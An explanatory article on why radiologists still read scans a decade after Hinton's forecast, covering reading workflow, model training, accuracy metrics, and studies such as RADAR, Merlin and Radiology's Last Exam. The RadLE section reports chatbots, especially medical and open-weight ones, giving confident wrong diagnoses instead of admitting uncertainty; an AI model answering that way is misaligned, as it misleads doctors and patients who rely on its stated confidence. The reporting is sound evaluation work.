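# Why radiologists still read scans after a decade of image-reading AI

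## What was AI expected to do to radiologists, and how is a scan read?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body and report their findings to other doctors. The images come from X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and related techniques. Over the past decade, companies and university groups have built many artificial intelligence (AI) programs for the same work. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Yet *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists are in short supply in 2026.

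### The 2016 forecast and its correction

On October 27, 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He was speaking on a panel at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a conference that the Creative Destruction Lab held at Toronto's Rotman School of Management. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote who is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down." As The New Republic quotes him, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, would outperform radiologists "within five years," though he allowed that "it might be 10 years."

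Data Skeptic, a data science podcast, names that conference as the place where Hinton made the remark. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Hinton remembers making the remark in a lecture at a hospital, so he may well have made it more than once.

Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, collected similar forecasts that others made in 2016, when he says the hype peaked. An article in the New England Journal of Medicine predicted that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists. The founder of Google's deep learning project expected AI to replace radiologists sooner than it would replace their executive assistants.

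Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was well placed to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task. But his advice to stop training radiologists depends on many other things, including what else radiologists do, and he had no special knowledge of those. In a book written after the conference, Gans and his co-authors listed work that people would still do in the short and medium term even if the prediction came true: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine, perhaps because of information it lacks. They left open whether radiologists would do that work.

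Hinton has since revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that AI would take another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most images.

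He gave his fullest account in June 2026, in Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He conceded that he had overlooked elastic demand, meaning that doctors order more scans when scans cost less to read. He also admitted to knowing too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and did nothing but interpret scans. He still believes AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted "in a few very tricky cases" and otherwise doing different work, such as discussing treatment with patients. This goes further than the partnership he described to the Times a year earlier. That partnership may be a stage on the way, but he has not put a date on either.

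### From request to signed report

John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, is blunter about the error. He says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology." Following one scan through a hospital helps explain what radiology involves. The patient in this invented example is a 64-year-old former smoker who has coughed for two months and is losing weight. Her family doctor requests a CT scan of the chest.

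The request includes a question, such as whether there is a tumor, and a few lines of history. Before the patient is scanned, a radiologist, or a technologist following the department's rules, chooses a protocol, which sets the part of the body to cover, how thin to make the slices, and whether to inject a dye that makes blood vessels stand out. Poor choices can make the question unanswerable. Langlotz recalls that when engineers first demonstrated MRI, some people speculated that radiologists would disappear because the pictures made abnormalities so obvious. But the machines needed extensive configuration, and the people interpreting the images had to understand the physics well enough to tell an artifact from a disease.

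A radiologic technologist, who is not a doctor and does not write the report, then runs the scanner. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a shortage of these technologists in the San Francisco area. Developers are already exploring the use of AI at this step to shorten scans and clean up artifacts.

The finished images join a queue called the worklist. The blogger ameyarad, in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, describes a typical day of tens if not hundreds of scans, and Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 in a night shift. Triage software checks each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, toward the top of the list, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

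When the patient's turn comes, the radiologist reads the request, looks through her record and puts any earlier scans beside the new one. Suppose there is a spot 9 millimeters across in the right lung. It is probably harmless if it was the same size three years ago, but probably not if it was 4 millimeters last year. The radiologist also has to search the rest of the scan, since the cause of the cough may lie somewhere that nobody asked about. Software can help by marking suspicious spots. This is called computer-aided detection (CAD), a term that mostly refers to the tools that preceded deep learning. Other software takes measurements. *Deep Learning in Radiology* (Erickson, Korfiatis and colleagues, 2018) describes networks that trace the boundary of an organ so that a computer can work out its volume, and others that predict a property of a region, such as whether it is malignant.

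The report has two main parts. Under "findings," the radiologist describes what the images show, including what is normal. Under "impression," the radiologist answers the doctor's question, listing conclusions in order of importance and often adding a recommendation, such as a biopsy for a growing nodule that is suspicious for cancer. AI can draft either part. Chang's company, Rad AI, sells software that writes the impression, and says it saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. The radiologist corrects the draft, signs it and takes responsibility for it. If the scan shows something urgent, such as a clot in the arteries of the lung, the radiologist phones the doctor.

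AI can also read scans autonomously, meaning that its result stands without a doctor looking at the image. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* names IDx-DR as one of the few products with FDA clearance to work this way. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, which is strictly speaking eye care rather than radiology.

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time directly interpreting images, the part of the job that software could take over. They spent the rest on things like supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching and revising protocols. The share must be much higher for a radiologist who works from home and reads scans all day, and the job of Hinton's former student was evidently closer to that.

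### How a model learns to read images

Older CAD programs relied on features that engineers chose by hand, such as the shape of a lump or the sharpness of its margin. A deep learning model instead learns which image features are useful, as *Deep learning in breast imaging* explains. This is the main reason it outperforms older programs when there is enough data.

To train a network, a developer collects labeled scans, say 100,000 chest X-rays, each marked 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and, through layers of arithmetic, computes a score *p* between 0 and 1. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable weights, which are more or less random at the start, so the first scores are worthless. A formula then gives each score a penalty that grows with its distance from the label, commonly −ln *p* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*)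 when it is 0. For an X-ray with pneumonia, the penalty is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and goes on to the next batch of scans. After many passes through the data, the developer tests the model on scans that were not used in training.

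This procedure includes no definition of pneumonia. Using any pattern that correlates with the label lowers the penalty, whether or not a doctor would consider it a sign of disease. Erickson and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find out which patterns a network uses.

Good labels are expensive. Mousa describes training sets in which two or three experts must agree on the diagnosis, or a pathology result must confirm it. But hospitals already hold millions of scans with radiologists' reports attached, and developers have found ways to train models on these. One way is to use a program to convert the report text into labels, such as 1 for "right lower lobe pneumonia" and 0 for "lungs are clear", and then train as before. Another is to skip the labels and train on images and text together. The model is given a batch of scans and a batch of reports and has to match each scan to its own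 report, or it has to write the report word by word and is penalized for departing from what the radiologist wrote. Models that take images and text together and answer in text are called vision-language models.

Radiology reports are an inexpensive but imperfect source of training data. Radiologists leave out what they think is irrelevant, so a patient may have a disease that the report doesn't mention. They also describe findings as "unchanged" since an earlier scan that the model may never have been given. If a radiologist missed something, the model learns to miss it too.

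Most products on the market are single-finding classifiers, which answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest CT shows nodules. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would get separate answers instead of a description of the scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of imaging in the United States. To show how much these models leave out, Langlotz cites a catalog of radiology diagnoses with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and observations and more than 50,000 causal links between them. Radiologists train to recognize the rare entries as well as the common ones.

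A generalist model is meant to cover much more of that catalog by using a single network for many findings, sometimes across several types of scan. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), describes a model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, published in Science in September 2026, as the first general imaging AI at expert level. Such models weaken Langlotz's objection, which he aimed at the tools of 2019. They are also harder to test, because each finding needs its own check and a hospital may have only a handful of cases of a rare disease.

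### What the accuracy figures mean

Measuring how accurately a model or a radiologist reads scans takes at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. The chance that a flagged person is ill depends on both of these and on prevalence, the share of the people scanned who have the disease.

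Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6 percent. A model reads the images with 90 percent sensitivity and 93 percent specificity. It flags 54 of the 60 cancers (0.90 × 60). It also flags 7 percent of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 696 false alarms.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 696 | 750 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,244 | 9,250 |
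| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 54 of the 750 flags, about 7 percent, are cancers. This surprises most people at first, since the model sounds about 90 percent accurate by either measure. The share is low because few of the women have cancer, and a human reader with the same two percentages would raise just as many false alarms. Smithsonian magazine notes that most diseases are relatively uncommon, so the problem occurs throughout medicine. Somebody or something has to sort the 54 cancers from the 696 false alarms. The figures for the women the model clears are much more reassuring, with 6 missed cancers among 9,250, or about one in 1,500.

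If the same model reads scans from 10,000 women of whom 1,000 have cancer, perhaps because all 10,000 came in with a lump, it finds 900 cancers and raises 630 false alarms. A flag is now right 59 percent of the time. The difference comes from the pretest probability, which is how likely the disease is before the scan is read, given everything else known about the patient. Unlike a reader who knows about the lump, a model that receives only the image cannot take it into account.

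The third common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve." A model gives each scan a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so a single model has many possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two cancers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy scans score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cancer scores higher in five of the six pairings of a cancer with a healthy scan, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC doesn't account for how common the disease is, so a model with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms in a screening program, where few people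 have the disease.

### Five candidate explanations

Three of the proposed explanations for why radiologists still read scans concern the reading itself. Radiologists may have information about the patient that the model lacks, as with the lump. Models may have flaws that don't show up in an average score. Or radiologists and models may make different mistakes, so that a radiologist catches errors that would otherwise reach the patient.

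The other two answers could hold even if the models read perfectly. One is law and the related payment rules. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The other is demand, which Hinton says he overlooked. More scans could keep radiologists employed however good the software gets, but demand alone does not explain why a radiologist has to look at each image. The best evidence for telling these explanations apart should come from places where nobody looks at the images.

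## How accurate is AI when it and radiologists each read alone?

In tests on past cases, AI models built for one kind of scan now match or beat the average radiologist on many narrow tasks, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why radiologists still read scans. General chatbots still do worse than radiologists on difficult cases. The best of them come close in plain accuracy, but they fall behind mostly because they give wrong answers with high confidence.

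### CheXNet and pneumonia

In November 2017, Pranav Rajpurkar, Jeremy Irvin and colleagues at Stanford University made an early and much-publicized claim that AI had beaten radiologists. They trained a network called CheXNet on a public collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays. The model and four radiologists then each marked 420 other X-rays for pneumonia, and the researchers scored all five by how well their marks agreed with the others'. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of pneumonias caught with the share of pneumonia marks that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

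Both scores are low because radiologists often disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. The experiment showed that the model agreed with four radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another, which does not establish that it was better than radiologists at detecting pneumonia.

Critics focused on the training labels, which a text-mining program had extracted from old reports. When the Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through the images, many of the labels did not match what he saw. The four radiologists had relabeled the test images, so the bad labels affected the model's training more than its test score. Still, CheXNet checked for only one finding, so no hospital could have replaced a radiologist with it.

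### How DAMO RADAR matches organs to sentences

DAMO RADAR, Alibaba's general model, reads abdominal CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye. Its developers tested it on 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures.

The same group had previously built a separate model for each cancer. According to 新智元, finding and labeling cases, training, and testing took two or three years for each new disease. Zhang Jianpeng, a senior algorithm specialist at DAMO Academy, wondered whether a lifetime would be long enough at that speed. Training on hospital reports avoids the labeling, but the usual method, matching a whole scan to a whole report, works poorly on the abdomen. In *一次识别146种病症！湖畔实验室登上《科学》，研发专家级通用医疗影像模型* (赵 and 张, 2026), Zhang says the signal in CT data is too sparse. A scan has hundreds of slices, and the disease may occupy a small patch on a few of them. A model can learn to match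 scans with reports quite well without using that patch.

Zhang watched doctors reading scans in the hospital and saw that they checked one organ after another. The group turned this habit into a training method. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (Shui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail for an earlier model, fVLM.

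First, a program outlines 104 structures on each scan. The researchers have to merge these into 36 because reports are often vague. A radiologist may write "lung inflammation" without naming one of the five lobes, so a separate outline for each lobe would have no matching sentence.

Next, a language model splits the report into the same 36 parts. A list of terms catches what the model misses, so that "jejunum" counts as small intestine. If the report doesn't mention an organ, the program adds a sentence saying the organ shows no significant abnormality, on the assumption that the radiologist would have mentioned a problem.

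Then training begins. One network turns each organ's part of the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each sentence. The similarity *s* between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Take the pancreases of three patients. The probability that the model gives to the right sentence for the first pancreas is

*p* = exp(*s*₁/*τ*) / [exp(*s*₁/*τ*) + exp(*s*₂/*τ*) + exp(*s*₃/*τ*)]

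where *s*₁ is its similarity to its own sentence, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are its similarities to the other two patients' sentences, and *τ* is an adjustable number that controls how much small differences count. With similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and *τ* at 0.5, *p* is 0.62. The penalty, again −ln *p*, is 0.48. The model compares pancreases only with sentences about pancreases, so it can't lower the penalty by using something elsewhere in the abdomen.

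This creates a new difficulty because only 0.2 percent of the scans in the fVLM collection were normal throughout, but many individual organs were. Suppose the first two patients both have a healthy pancreas, and the model rates both sentences at 0.8. Then *p* falls to 0.45 and the penalty rises to 0.81, although the model has made no mistake. Shui and colleagues therefore changed the targets so that training no longer pushes apart two healthy organs, or two organs with similar disease. On 54 diseases, fVLM reached an average AUC of 0.813, 12.9 points better than matching whole scans to whole reports and 8 points better than ordinary training on labels.

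RADAR checks a new scan for a finding by comparing the relevant organ with two sentences, one describing the finding and one denying it, and scores the scan by which fits better. It shows the radiologist a heat map of the suspicious area. Because RADAR doesn't write text as a chatbot does, it can't produce a fluent description of something absent from the image, but it can still choose the wrong sentence.

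### How well RADAR reads

*RADAR*, the page where the developers released the model's files, lists a training set of more than 400,000 scans and 15 million pairs, each consisting of an organ and its text. That is about 36 pairs per scan, as expected from the method.

The model's AUC averaged 0.913 over the 146 findings on 39,160 examinations from routine practice. 新智元 reports that the average was only slightly lower, about 0.895, at eight other hospitals, each of which could test between 68 and 136 of the findings. On 27,267 emergency scans, the AUC averaged 0.904 over 17 common causes of acute abdominal pain, although the developers had not specially trained the model for these scans. In two further groups of patients, whose diagnoses were confirmed by pathology, the most reliable check, the AUC for cancers of the liver, pancreas, stomach and colon or rectum ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

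These are good figures for so broad a model, but an AUC that would be respectable for a single-finding classifier still leaves many false alarms to sort out when a model checks for many findings at once. For a rough illustration, assume that the scores of healthy and diseased scans follow two bell curves of equal width. A model with an AUC of 0.913 can then catch 74 percent of cases of a disease if it wrongly flags 10 percent of the people without it. Across 146 findings, that would mean about 15 false alarms per scan. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1 percent would cut this to one or two per scan, but the model would then catch only about 34 percent of cases. The real curves differ from finding to finding, and the model must do better than this on many of them.

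RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, 11 of them senior and 15 junior, separately read scans of 300 patients. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), RADAR did better on average than all the junior radiologists and eight of the senior ones. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than RADAR.

When the same radiologists read with RADAR's help, their sensitivity rose by about 10 percent and their average reading time fell by 30.7 percent. In some of the tests, juniors with the model had higher sensitivity than seniors. Sensitivity can rise just because a reader flags more, so the gain is worth having only if false alarms don't rise too. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital that helped develop RADAR, told 新智元 that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes for an abdominal CT and that the department does 4,000 to 5,000 CT scans a day. If the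 30.7 percent saving held up in daily work, it would be six to nine minutes per abdominal scan.

Xiao worries about junior radiologists, who write reports close to a senior's standard with the model but return to their own standard without it. Xiao would therefore have radiologists read each scan before the model checks it, then work out the reason for any finding that only the model caught. Reading every scan in full first would presumably lose much of the time the model saves.

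### Merlin and two cancer models

The closest American counterpart to RADAR is Merlin, a Stanford model for abdominal CT published in Nature in 2026. According to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), the researchers trained Merlin on more than 15,000 scans, each linked to its report and to diagnosis codes from the patient's medical record. They then tested it on more than 50,000 new scans from four hospitals. The tests covered 752 tasks, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. Given two scans and a diagnosis code, Merlin picked the scan more likely to carry the code 81 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.81), averaged over 692 codes. On 102 of the codes it reached 90 percent.

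These tests compared Merlin with other models, not with radiologists, so the results don't show whether Merlin or a radiologist reads scans better. Some of the tasks are also ones radiologists don't normally do. In one, Merlin compared scans of healthy people and identified which of them was at higher risk of developing a chronic disease, such as diabetes or osteoporosis, within five years. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for another model. A head-to-head test of reading scans would not measure this ability.

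Some studies compare radiologists more directly with AI built to detect a single cancer. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer* is unusually careful for such a study, because the investigators fixed their analysis plan in advance. They first tested whether the AI's AUC was at most 0.05 below the radiologists', and only then whether it was higher. The AI's AUC was 0.92 on 1,130 patients whose scans the developers had kept out of training. For a subset of 391 patients, EMJ's *AI Outperforms Radiologists in Pancreatic Cancer Detection* gives a pooled AUC of 0.88 for 68 radiologists from 12 countries. The AI was significantly better on that subset.

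A large study of prostate MRI, published in Radiology in October 2026, shows how much a verdict on AI's accuracy can depend on the chosen threshold. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that an international team trained a model called PI-CAI-2B on 18,471 MRI scans and tested it on three outside groups of men. One group of 476 had come for diagnosis, and the other two, of 1,108 and 390, came from screening studies. The model's AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89 for cancers of Gleason grade group 2 or higher, the ones doctors most want to find.

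The team also chose a cautious threshold, at which the model caught 73 to 76 percent of cancers and cleared 88 to 90 percent of men without cancer. In the larger screening group, the model found 26 percent more high-grade cancers than radiologists had, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller group, it found about as many significant cancers as radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by 19 percent. A hospital could not have predicted from the AUCs which result it would get.

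The investigators in Hall's report call AI's performance in detecting prostate cancer "comparable" to that of radiologists working without it. This fits the mixed biopsy results better than the report's opening suggestion that AI may detect more cancer.

### Systems that write the report

Detecting a disease is only part of writing a report that a doctor can use. In a 2026 study in the American Journal of Roentgenology, radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged reports that four AI systems had written on 212 chest X-rays. Seah, in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, says the radiologists accepted up to 75.5 percent of the reports from Harrison.Rad 1 and between 16 and 57 percent of those from the other systems. Seah has an interest in the result as chief medical and AI officer of Harrison.ai, which makes Harrison.Rad 1. The radiologists who judged the reports were independent.

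Seah also describes an earlier exercise that is more useful here because it included human reports. At the American College of Radiology's 2025 meeting, 113 radiologists rated reports without knowing whether a radiologist or the AI had written them. They found 65.4 percent of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6 percent of the radiologists' reports. The AI did clearly worse, but the raters also found about one in five of the human reports unacceptable.

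Seah argues that training on hospital images gives specialist systems a lead that general models are unlikely to close. In Harrison.ai's own mock version of a British radiology examination, its newer model scored 86.5, above the pass mark of 73.2, while the best general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 44. The company has not released the questions. Seah's argument is plausible because scans linked to reports and outcomes are kept in hospitals, not on the public internet. But general models have improved quickly on the one hard test that has been used to measure them for more than a year.

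### General chatbots and Radiology's Last Exam

That test is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The researchers built it because patients and doctors had begun showing scans to ordinary chatbots. Radiologists at several institutions sent in difficult cases, and two experienced colleagues chose 50: 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray cases. Each had a single definite diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots each gave one diagnosis per case. An exactly right diagnosis earned one point, and a partly right one earned half a point. The researchers ran each chatbot three times and averaged the results.

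When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the lab gave it the same 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports one run through the web interface and the average of three runs through Google's programming interface, at a setting that allows more reasoning.

| Reader | Score on RadLE version 1 |
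|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

With only 50 cases, small gaps could be due to chance, including Gemini's lead of three points out of 50 over the trainees in the web run. The jump from 30 to 51 percent or more in about three months is much less likely to be due to chance.

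For example, in one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 never reliably located the appendix. It switched between two kinds of intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into another, then considered Crohn's disease, and finally answered intussusception, which was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, ruled out several similar conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis.

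Version 2.0 of the test has 200 cases, and the lab ran 16 models on it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the new scoring. Readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know." With full confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. "I don't know" scores zero, and the maximum total is 2,000.

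Suppose two readers both get 120 of the 200 cases right with full confidence. The first is equally confident about the other 80 but gets them all wrong, and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400 points. The second says "I don't know" to 50 of those 80 and loses points only on the remaining 30, and scores 1,200 − 300 = 900. Their accuracy is the same, but a doctor could rely far more on the second reader's answers.

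The panel of radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was again the top model and almost matched the radiologists, so most of the remaining gap comes from models answering when they are likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder, several would have ranked much higher if they had guessed less. Models with downloadable weights and models trained specifically for medicine did worst in this respect, attempting nearly every case and often giving confident wrong answers. This seems to conflict with Seah's case for specialist models, though a medical chatbot and a system trained on a hospital's own archive may have little in common besides being called specialists.

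A third measure, the handover index, combines how reliable a model's answers are when it works alone, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes doubtful ones to a radiologist. The number of cases matters because a model that handed over everything would be safe but useless. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on this index, which is probably the most relevant of the three measures for a hospital that wants software to handle part of the worklist. A weakness of both this index and the main score is that someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. The main scoring rule rewards a confident answer, on average, whenever it is more likely right than wrong, a standard few patients would accept for a cancer diagnosis.

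The leading chatbot developers have since released newer models, and the lab plans to add new models as they come out. Scores rose quickly on version 1, so 758 probably understates what the best current model could do.

Radiologists can be overconfident too. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals diagnosed only about 37 percent of hard X-rays correctly but remained very confident. The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 also earned less than half the available points. They judged their own limits better than the models did, but still not well.

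### Why these scores can mislead

Nearly all of these results come from reader studies, in which radiologists read a fixed set of past cases under test conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 comparisons of AI with human readers, mostly on X-rays. Eighteen used old scans, and none measured whether patients ended up healthier. Image-analysis models did well on fractures and some chest findings, but less well on subtle findings and poor images. The review is small, partly because its search of the main medical database was limited to clinical trials, but larger reviews have found similar weaknesses. The 2026 review cites a survey of 535 deep-learning studies, of which 98 percent were retrospective and only 31 percent used data from outside the developers' own source.

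Reader studies also contain far more disease than ordinary practice. In the pancreas study, 37 percent of the patients whose scans the radiologists read had cancer. This high proportion keeps the number of scans manageable. If one scan in 1,000 showed pancreatic cancer, each radiologist would have had to read 144,000 scans to see the 144 cancers in the test. But a radiologist who notices that about a third of the patients have cancer may start to suspect it more readily, while the proportion doesn't affect a model with a fixed threshold. The study would then be comparing the model with radiologists who aren't reading as they do at work.

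The choice of cases can favor either AI or radiologists. Datta and colleagues point out that many earlier tests used common diseases with obvious signs, which made AI look better than it would on a real worklist. Their own test tends to favor radiologists. It uses cases of the kind that separate experts from novices, including cases typical of the board examinations that radiologists study for, and the two radiologists who chose them had both seen each diagnosis in the previous five years. The radiologists' 83 percent score on these cases doesn't mean that they get 17 percent of ordinary scans wrong, and GPT-5's 30 percent is weak evidence of how it would do on a routine broken wrist.

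Measuring accuracy also requires a reference answer, which often comes from a radiologist. If it comes from the original report, anything the model correctly spots that the radiologist missed is scored as a false alarm. When DAMO Academy ran PANDA, its earlier model for pancreatic cancer, on the scans of 20,530 people, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, according to 新智元. All 31 would have counted as errors if scored against the original reports. Using reports can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because any habitual mistake it has picked up from radiologists is scored as correct. Pathology avoids both problems, but doctors take tissue only from patients they already suspect of having a disease, so it can't establish the diagnosis for everyone whose scan looked normal.

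Test conditions differ from work in ways that are harder to measure. In a reader study, missing a tumor doesn't harm a patient and a false alarm doesn't lead to a needless biopsy, so some radiologists may concentrate less. Others may do better than usual because the phone doesn't ring and they don't have 150 other scans to finish before morning.

Finally, most of these tests withhold information that radiologists normally have. 澎湃新闻 notes that in practice doctors would weigh the patient's complaint, medical history and laboratory results alongside the CT scan. RadLE was stricter still, giving the chatbots only an image and an instruction to name the single most specific diagnosis, without the patient's age, symptoms or earlier scans.

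## What do patient history and earlier scans add?

Radiologists usually have more than the image to work from, unlike the chatbots in Radiology's Last Exam, which had to name a diagnosis from the image alone. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) lists what a doctor's request for a scan can include: the current problem, past illnesses, medications, the suspected diagnosis and the question the doctor wants answered. Hospital records add laboratory results, notes on operations and earlier scans. In the South African *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 95.8 percent of radiologists said they compare a new scan with previous ones when these are available.

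Two patients can have identical images and need different reports. Only a previous scan could show whether the lung nodule in the earlier example was growing. Air under the diaphragm on a chest X-ray often comes from a hole in the stomach or bowel, which is an emergency, but it can also be air that entered during abdominal surgery, some of which can remain for days. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely cause, but if the patient has no cough, blood becomes more plausible, and so does cancer.

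Better reading of pixels would not settle these cases. A model would need the same information as the radiologist.

### The same flag in two patients

Suppose a model checks chest X-rays for pneumonia with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. It flags 90 percent of patients who have pneumonia and 10 percent of those who don't, so a flag is nine times as common among patients with the disease. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, a flag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9.

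The first patient feels well and is having an X-ray before a minor operation. Her pretest probability is 2 percent, or odds of 2 to 98. A flag raises the odds to 18 to 98, or about 16 percent. The second patient has a fever and a bad cough, and his pretest probability is 40 percent, or odds of 40 to 60. A flag raises his odds to 360 to 60, or about 86 percent. If the model clears the X-ray instead, the odds fall by the same factor of nine. That leaves the first patient at 0.2 percent and the second at about 7 percent, which might be high enough for his doctor to prescribe antibiotics anyway.

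This arithmetic doesn't require a radiologist. The family doctor knows about the fever and could combine it with the model's flag, and so could a simple program. Giving the history to whoever reads the image therefore needs another justification.

The factor of nine may not hold for everybody. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) estimated each patient's pretest probability from notes that doctors had written before the X-ray. Standard image models did worse on patients whose notes suggested a higher risk, though the analysis could not rule out that sick and healthy are simply harder to tell apart among such patients. Either way, a factor that a developer measured on all patients together could be too high for the man with the fever.

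### How history changes a reading

History also affects what a radiologist notices. Berbaum and colleagues tested this in 1994, in one of the experiments that Castillo and colleagues review. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their accuracy score was 0.675 when they knew only the child's age and sex, and 0.745 when they read the history before looking at the image. When they read it only after looking, the score was 0.693, which was not significantly better than with no history. The readers seem to have used the history to decide where to look and what to look for, because the order should not have mattered if history only changed the odds of disease.

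Other experiments in the review fit this explanation. Seven people reading X-rays of injured limbs were right 72 percent of the time when the request named only the injured part, such as a hand, and 80 percent when it gave the exact site of the symptoms. In a study of neck MRI, radiologists described a certain abnormality of the vertebral arteries every time the request included a question about those arteries, and never otherwise.

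The size of the benefit varies widely. Sixteen of the 20 studies in the review measured accuracy, and most found an improvement. Two found none, including one in which five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays. *Radiology reporting*, an article on how radiologists write reports, says the harm from missing history may be overestimated, citing a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists improved only from 77 to 80 percent when they received relevant information. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022) found a larger gain. Three radiologists read CT scans of 84 people, 64 of them with cancer, and their accuracy in detecting primary tumors rose from 77 to 87 percent with clinical information. The reader with one year's experience gained most, from 70 to 86 percent, and was the only one whose improvement was statistically significant.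 All three read the scans without the information first and with it three months later, so some of the gain could have come from having seen the scans before.

History seems to matter most when the image is ambiguous. In another study from the review, Mullins and colleagues looked at patients with possible strokes. On CT, which often shows little in the first hours, radiologists caught 52 percent of strokes when the request mentioned a stroke and 38 percent when it didn't. On MRI, they caught about 95 percent either way. Better scanners may therefore reduce the value of history for some diseases.

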